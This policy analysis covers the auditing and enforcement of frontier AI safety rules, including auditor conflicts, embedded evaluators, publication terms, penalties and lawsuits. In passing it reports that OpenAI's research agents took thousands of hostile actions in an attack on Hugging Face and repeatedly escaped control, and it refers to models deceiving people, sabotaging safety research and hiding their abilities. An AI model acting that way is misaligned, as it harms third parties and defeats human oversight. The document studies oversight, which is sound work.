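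It is unclear how much of the recent improvement in inspection results is real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that the four largest firms' latest improvement happened by chance at 1 in 14,000. The article notes that the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. It suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, but calls this speculation because the process is confidential.

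EY offers a more flattering explanation for the low deficiency rate, crediting a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The rate has also been low before. *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) puts the four firms' combined rate at 12 percent in 2020. PCAOB staff reported in October that audit quality had kept improving across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*).

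Regulators have become less aggressive in other ways. *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (Brattle Group, 2026) counts 39 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 the year before. Penalties fell by 66 percent to $17.9 million. *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule that would require the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control.

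An agency that inspected AI auditors could have the same problem, because an administration that weakened the inspectors would probably see fewer bad results. Requiring the agency to publish how many of its inspectors' proposed findings it had dropped, and why, would partly solve this. Congress or a state legislature could then at least see whether the deficiency rate fell because audits improved or because the agency dropped more findings.

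### Credit ratings and breast implants

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A strict agency could lose the business to a rival, and many securities with top ratings later lost much of their value. Reputation was supposed to be the main safeguard, since investors should have stopped trusting an agency whose ratings were wrong, but the agencies had earned their fees by the time investors could see the errors.

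Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. Griffin and Tang found that a credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to its business side, and that the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

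Under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, the credit rating agencies would charge banks upfront for their work so that a bank could not pay only for a rating it liked, but the bank still chose the agency.

A private certifier also failed to notice a dangerous product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. European law let manufacturers choose and pay a private body to approve their quality controls, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice, and never examined its business records or had the implants tested. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010.

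The European Union's top court ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. It had to act only if it had evidence that something might be wrong, but a certifier that didn't look was unlikely to find such evidence. European rules now require surprise audits of these manufacturers at least once every five years.

PIP's fraud shows the danger of limiting auditors' access more clearly than the danger of having companies pay them, since even an auditor with no financial interest could have missed the silicone on a visit the company expected. AI auditors need the freedom to choose what they examine and when. If a developer knew which week an auditor would check its access logs, it could follow its testing rules that week and ignore them for the rest of the year.

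### How AI evaluators pay for their work

AI evaluators get their money in several ways. METR relies largely on donors and foundations, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, started in 2023 with philanthropic grants. The Greek news site Newmoney.gr, citing CNBC, reports that METR announced about $71 million in funding pledges over six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million for all of 2024. OpenAI did not pay METR for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it provided free computing credits. Vals AI, which tests how well AI systems do specialised work, raised $40 million from investors in August.

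Funding audits through donations removes the direct financial conflict, but the money depends on donors' priorities and may not cover yearly audits of every large developer. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI laboratory at the Wharton business school, points out that evaluators have few resources compared with AI companies and may fear losing future work if they report negative findings.

Anthropic will itself pay the company it has chosen to evaluate it. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first "embedded evaluator" is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already ran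 a joint business group.

Accenture could lose other business if its evaluators upset Anthropic, a conflict of interest that resembles Andersen's with Enron before Sarbanes-Oxley. A group of evaluators that includes METR says in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. California's AB 1405 restricts conflicts of interest, but its registration requirement does not begin until 2029. Anthropic says it is paying for Faculty's work because it is urgent, and that pooled or public money should eventually fund independent evaluation.

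Anthropic has also brought in METR. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who welcomed the access but warned that METR's six researchers could not audit a frontier developer. He thinks they would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents.

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other groups on November 16. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI says it gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs.

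### Who decides what the public can read

Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that on October 5 both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

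Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Both companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival, which is reasonable when evaluators have access to source code and training methods. But a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For example, if a new training method makes a model harder to monitor, an evaluator may not be able to explain the risk without describing the method.

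The terms so far vary a great deal:

| Review | What the public can read | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack | A detailed report | OpenAI redacted non-public information |
| METR and Redwood Research's pilot review at OpenAI, July to August | A broad summary of a 61-page report | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
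| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Two reports | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Anthropic with evaluators it already knows | What the evaluators choose, according to Anthropic | No control over methods or conclusions, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic with new evaluators | Reports that Anthropic has approved | Anthropic may comment on and approve reports |

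The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the July pilot. These were the worst for readers, who could not tell from the summary whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is considerably better. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. That should discourage OpenAI from refusing too often, but readers still won't know what the employee said.

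A developer can influence a report without paying for it or rejecting any of its conclusions, as happened with METR and Redwood Research's Hugging Face report. After hearing from OpenAI, they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also acknowledged that some of their choices reflected a worry that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They were unusually candid about this, and the report was still very damaging to OpenAI. An evaluator that was less confident or needed a fee might have made more concessions.

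An opinion column in the Financial Express suggests a sensible way to divide authority over an evaluator's report. The company could correct factual errors and supply more evidence, but the evaluator would control the conclusions. An independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what was too dangerous to publish, and the report would record any serious disagreement. California could try this when it writes its rules for independent verification organizations (IVOs), at least for developers that choose to hire one.

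### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also need employees who feel able to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

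Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

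OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It also says it found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It has not said what the breach was, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

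The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened, and METR was one of the four groups that signed agreements in November. But other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, whether or not OpenAI had good reason to dismiss their colleagues.

The developer and the auditor would both benefit from agreeing, before an audit, on clear written rules about what employees may discuss and which secrets need special handling. A statute could forbid the developer from punishing anyone who answered an auditor's questions honestly within those rules. The company could still dismiss an employee who gave the auditor's contact details to a rival or copied unrelated files, but it would have to say which rule the employee had broken.

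### Comparing the remedies

A simple calculation helps in comparing the ways to keep an auditor honest. Let G be the future business an auditor would gain by being lenient, c the chance that someone repeats the audit, d the chance that the repeat check exposes the leniency, and L what the auditor would then lose. Looking only at money, honesty pays when:

c × d × L > G

Suppose a lenient report would win an auditor two more yearly contracts worth $1 million each, so the gain from leniency, G, is $2 million. If a regulator repeats 20 percent of audits and each repeat has an 80 percent chance of exposing a lenient report, the auditor's loss from exposure, L, must exceed $12.5 million for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. A small audit firm may not have that much to lose. If the regulator instead repeats part of every audit, with the same 80 percent chance of exposing leniency, L only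 has to exceed $2.5 million.

Each remedy changes a different part of the calculation:

| Remedy | Main effect | Experience elsewhere | Difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a regulator | Reduces G, because the developer can't reward leniency with another contract | Part of the successful Gujarat package | Few qualified auditors, and the regulator could play favourites |
| Pooled fees | Reduces G, if the developer also can't choose the auditor | Part of the Gujarat package | Someone has to set the fees and share the costs |
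| Rotation | Limits G by ending each relationship after a few years | Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports | New auditors have to learn how each company works |
| Repeat checks | Increase c | Part of the Gujarat package, and the basis of American audit inspections | Less useful when experts disagree about the right answer |
| Liability for auditors | Increases L | The threat of ruin did not stop Andersen | Could drive small auditors out of the market |

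Assigning auditors to companies looks like the most valuable change, because it directly addresses why auditors are lenient. It is also very rare. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which audited companies did not hire their own auditors. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law left the matter to a study and further rulemaking, and the SEC never adopted the idea.

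Random assignment would be difficult with five developers and a handful of capable auditors, some of which specialise in only one kind of risk. A regulator could instead choose a qualified team for each developer and let the developer object only if it could show a conflict of interest or a security problem. The assignment should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than one year may work better in financial auditing, where it takes time to learn a client's books.

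The largest companies could afford pooled fees. Five audits at $1.5 million each, plus $500,000 to repeat part of each one, would cost $10 million a year, and every company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would already be spending billions on AI. The pool could charge each company according to its AI spending, so that a company would save nothing by choosing a cheap, careless audit. But if developers kept the right to choose their auditors, auditors would still compete to please them.

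Rotation is the weakest of these remedies on its own. An auditor who will lose a client after three years still wants to appeal to the next one, and in Gujarat a reputation for leniency could help. Changing the lead auditor but keeping the rest of the team, as American accounting firms do, might be more useful because the team keeps its knowledge of the company.

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their IVOs and would protect those IVOs from most lawsuits, so it depends heavily on extra assessments and the threat of losing a licence. The bill could require a second IVO, chosen by the Under Secretary of Commerce, to repeat part of every assessment, at least until officials knew which IVOs they could trust.

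None of the five remedies would give an evaluator a right to enter the company. Developers could legally refuse to invite METR back, so it worried about discouraging them from doing so. A compulsory audit with guaranteed access would remove much of that worry, provided the developer couldn't replace an auditor who had written an unwelcome report.

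## How each kind of rule can be enforced

An independent auditor who finds that a company has broken a promise can only report it. Someone with legal authority still has to act on the report, and the company may dispute what it promised.

### From a training run to a legal duty

To enforce a compute rule, officials have to learn that a training run is happening, establish how many operations it uses, and apply the resulting duty. Most laws rely on developers to report their own runs. The EU AI Act, for example, requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Officials who suspect that a company has failed to report a run can check its claims against cloud bills and chip records, but this is hardest when the company owns its data centre or trains abroad.

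The count of training operations is the strongest part of the process because both sides can recalculate it from the same records, so disputes are mostly about which operations to include. But a count above the threshold, such as 4 × 10^26 operations, shows only that the law covers the developer, not how careful the developer is.

How hard it is to check compliance with a compute rule depends on what the rule requires. Officials can easily check whether a company sent a notice. But if the company has to keep its risks acceptably low, officials need evidence from inside the company, and enforcing the rule becomes much like auditing.

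### From access to a remedy

An audit rule takes more steps to enforce. The auditor has to get access, reach a finding and report it. An official then has to prove that the company broke the law and make it fix the problem.

The law can do a lot to secure auditors' access to a developer's records, staff and systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer in the top tier could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for withholding them from its independent verification organization (IVO). Auditors' findings are also fairly reliable when they concern facts, such as whether staff tested a model before using it.

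Redactions can weaken enforcement. Illinois officials may see only a redacted audit report. The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials the full IVO report on request, and they could ask the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review a redaction they thought too broad. The bill seems to contradict itself on the ordinary compliance audit. One clause gives officials a redacted report, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

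The last two steps are the weakest, because a court may have to decide what a vague promise meant, and even a proven breach may lead only to a small fine.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework shows how much can depend on wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classified as a high cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards its framework required. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

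OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on test results and the judgment of the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. But the company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

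The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already scored highest on public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said he didn't find the framework ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

An auditor would have had to settle what the promise meant and whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model, so employees and outsiders could not challenge it before the release. If a company can clarify a promise when it wants to release a model, the promise gives little protection. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a statute could apply the same principle to safety frameworks. Companies would then have a reason to write clearly, although some might promise less.

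### Penalties and powers

Penalties vary by state. California's maximum is $1 million per violation (Regulatory Oversight, 2025), and it applies to large frontier developers (ZwillGen). Illinois sets a higher penalty for repeat violations than for first ones (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), and New York's RAISE Act uses the same two amounts.

| Law | Largest penalties | Express power to stop or restrict a model | Automatic consequence of a bad audit |
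|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None | None; the law requires no audit |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None | None; the law requires no audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement | None | None; the attorney general may sue |
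| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for violating an emergency order, and up to 10 years in prison if the violation is wilful | The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | No penalty or order; an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission may restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None; the Commission may investigate |

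None of these laws would automatically require a developer to fix its practices after an unfavorable audit. Even the 72-hour referral would only require the Secretary to consider an emergency order.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the US attorney general seek an injunction, a court order to comply with the law. An injunction could force a developer to follow its own framework, but it would be less useful when an IVO recommended an improvement that the bill did not require.

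State attorneys general could also enforce the federal law if they opted in to receive reports. But if the US attorney general later sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case to delay a stronger state case.

### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act after a preliminary decision that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.

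A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would need to state the facts and reasons for a final order in writing. That order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Together, the two orders could stop a model for 135 days before any renewal.

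Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law was unconstitutional. Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, officials would have to go to court within 72 hours. The bill's longer period gives the government more time to understand a technical danger, but an order based on a mistake or a political grudge could cost a company weeks of revenue before a judge reviewed it.

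The bill would also limit political discretion by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A court could strike down a restriction that bypassed this procedure. An official might still avoid the limit by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as export control.

Emergency orders work better against sudden dangers than against careless management. A developer that skipped every tenth safety test might never pose a risk the Secretary could call imminent, so the ordinary penalties would have to deter it.

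### What a fine means to a company with $50 billion in revenue

Imagine a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, or about $137 million a day:

| Penalty | Amount | Share of yearly revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| A repeat violation in Illinois or New York | $3 million | 0.006% | About half an hour |
| FRONTIER Act violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 0.06% | About 5 hours |
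| Violating an emergency order for 30 days | $300 million | 0.6% | About 2 days |
| FRONTIER Act violation lasting a year | $365 million | 0.7% | Less than 3 days |
| EU maximum | $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days |

A fine of $1 million a day sounds severe, but it would take only about 0.7 percent of what the company earned each day.

Whether a fine deters a violation also depends on the chance of getting caught. Let S be what the company saves by breaking the rule, F the fine, and q the chance that officials detect and prove the violation. Looking only at money, obeying the rule pays when:

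q × F > S

Suppose skipping a required safety test lets a developer release a model two weeks earlier, and each day is worth $10 million in extra profit. The developer gains $140 million. If officials have a 25 percent chance of proving the violation, the fine has to exceed $560 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average.

California's $1 million penalty would have almost no effect on this decision. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would reach only $14 million over the two weeks, so the violation would be profitable even if the company was certain to be caught. The EU's maximum of $1.5 billion would be enough, because the expected fine would be $375 million. But the Commission might impose much less, and a fine of $150 million would be enough only if the chance of proving the violation was at least 93 percent.

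Besides fines, bad publicity can deter companies. A company publicly found to have lied about safety could lose customers, and lawsuits can force it to hand over embarrassing documents. The threat of prison may also deter executives more than a fine deters their company, though the FRONTIER Act would reserve prison for wilful violations of emergency orders.

A penalty based on revenue grows with the company, so legislators don't have to keep raising it. It works badly against a well-funded laboratory with no sales, where the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million is useful. A better American rule might base the maximum penalty on revenue or AI spending, whichever is larger.

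### Europe's compute trigger and the regulator behind it

The EU AI Act is the main test of a compute threshold enforced by a regulator with real powers. Its duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model above its threshold of 10^25 operations. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but it has to show that its model is an exception whose specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays covered.

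The hypothetical efficient laboratory from the comparison of triggers would have to notify the Commission, because its final model alone took 7 × 10^25 operations. It might argue that the model performs poorly on every dangerous task, but it would have to test the model on those tasks and show officials the results, so even a successful challenge would produce useful evidence.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. It could therefore cover a small reasoning model that falls below the compute threshold, but this discretion makes the law less predictable. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

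Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support. Under the Code, a provider of a model with systemic risk writes a safety framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before releasing it. It must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. While evaluators are scarce, the second exception could excuse many providers.

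Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must show in some other way that it meets them.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers, demand documents, and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or require the provider to withdraw or recall it.

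The Commission can fine a provider as heavily for refusing access or supplying misleading information as for breaking its main duties. This gives it a much stronger guarantee of access than the Illinois auditor has. The compute threshold also makes it easy to decide which companies to question, but officials still have to make the hardest judgement, which is whether a company has done enough to reduce a risk that nobody can measure well.

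The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it is not yet clear whether it will use them against a large American company. A major fine could take years to decide and appeal.

The Act's duties mostly concern models that a provider puts on the European market, which leaves a gap for internal use. The research prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so those duties might not have applied to it. The American frameworks are better designed on this point because they must cover internal use.

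### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued the company on November 16.

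California's reported claims against OpenAI rely on general law instead of SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state also alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. It argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models. The state also says OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

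OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the state's claims.

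SB 53 did not cover the attack, and State Senator Scott Wiener considers that omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Illinois act has a similar weakness, since it treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, after lobbying against the law the year before.

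The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

The total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues cite Hugging Face's finding that the agents took more than 17,000 hostile actions. If each action were a violation, the same calculation would give $85 million, which the developer with $50 billion in revenue would take in over about 15 hours.

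An injunction would matter more, because it could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but it may struggle to show that OpenAI profited from testing an unreleased prototype.

The case also shows how late a lawsuit can come. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered the office's detailed questions. Four months after the attack, the state was still seeking information that an auditor with regular access might have had beforehand.

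### Deception law in other states

Laws against deception let officials act in states with no frontier AI law. In August, 15 attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They demanded that it preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced cyberattacks. They also warned that a court could punish OpenAI for destroying evidence, though the letter itself was not a court order.

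Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, mostly over ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Florida later asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agreed, it could impose something like an audit on one company without any statute requiring audits.

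Suing developers for deception would be an unreliable substitute for a general rule. These cases usually depend on what a company told the public, so a company that says less about safety gives officials fewer statements to challenge. Courts also decide one case at a time, and judges in different states could set conflicting conditions for the same developer.

Deception law would still be useful if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill penalises developers' false statements only in particular documents, such as transparency reports, disclosure statements and the reports they file after an IVO's assessment, so it would not cover a false promise in a blog post. The bill would leave in place general state laws that don't target AI developers, so suits like California's should be able to continue.

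Private groups have fewer options under the new AI laws. Illinois's act gives individuals no right to sue, according to Morrison Foerster. Private groups can still try suing under other laws. Public Citizen and other nonprofits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to pause AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian trade report that cites MediaPost.

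### Employees who report violations

Employees can supply evidence that officials lack. For example, the engineers who released GPT-5.3-Codex would know whether it had the disputed safeguards, which an outsider could only guess at from reading OpenAI's framework.

California's protection for whistleblowers is fairly weak. According to Regulatory Oversight, those who sue under SB 53 can get only injunctions and attorneys' fees. A court might order a company to reinstate a dismissed employee. The act would not compensate the employee for lost pay or a damaged career, though other employment laws might.

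The Illinois act protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre technician who reported seeing someone copy model weights might not be protected. Extending protection to everyone who works on frontier models, including contractors, would add little burden and could reveal problems that auditors miss when they check only a sample.

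The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, but it would not protect them from retaliation. This is a serious omission because the bill relies so much on what developers choose to disclose. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell a breach of confidentiality from a warning.

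Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of employees' reports. The summaries will be anonymous and combined, so the public may be able to see that complaints are rising but not which company they concern.

### Foreign developers and open weights

Suppose a company with no American office or assets trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes its weights. Illinois requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state. A company that ignored this rule could face daily penalties after a state agency hearing, but the state might never collect them. An auditor could do even less, because an audit requires the company to grant access.

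The European Union has somewhat more leverage. A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the Union before offering its model there, and this requirement also covers open models with systemic risk. If the provider ignored the Commission, officials could restrict the model's sale in Europe. This threat works best against companies that want European customers.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of an open model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly worked with them to evade the order. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

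Compute rules have a modest advantage when the developer is foreign. Researchers can sometimes estimate a model's training compute from its size, training data or test scores, so officials may at least learn that the model deserves attention. If its weights are published, officials could then test it without the developer's help. They would learn something about the model's abilities but very little about how the company guards its unreleased models or what it is training next.
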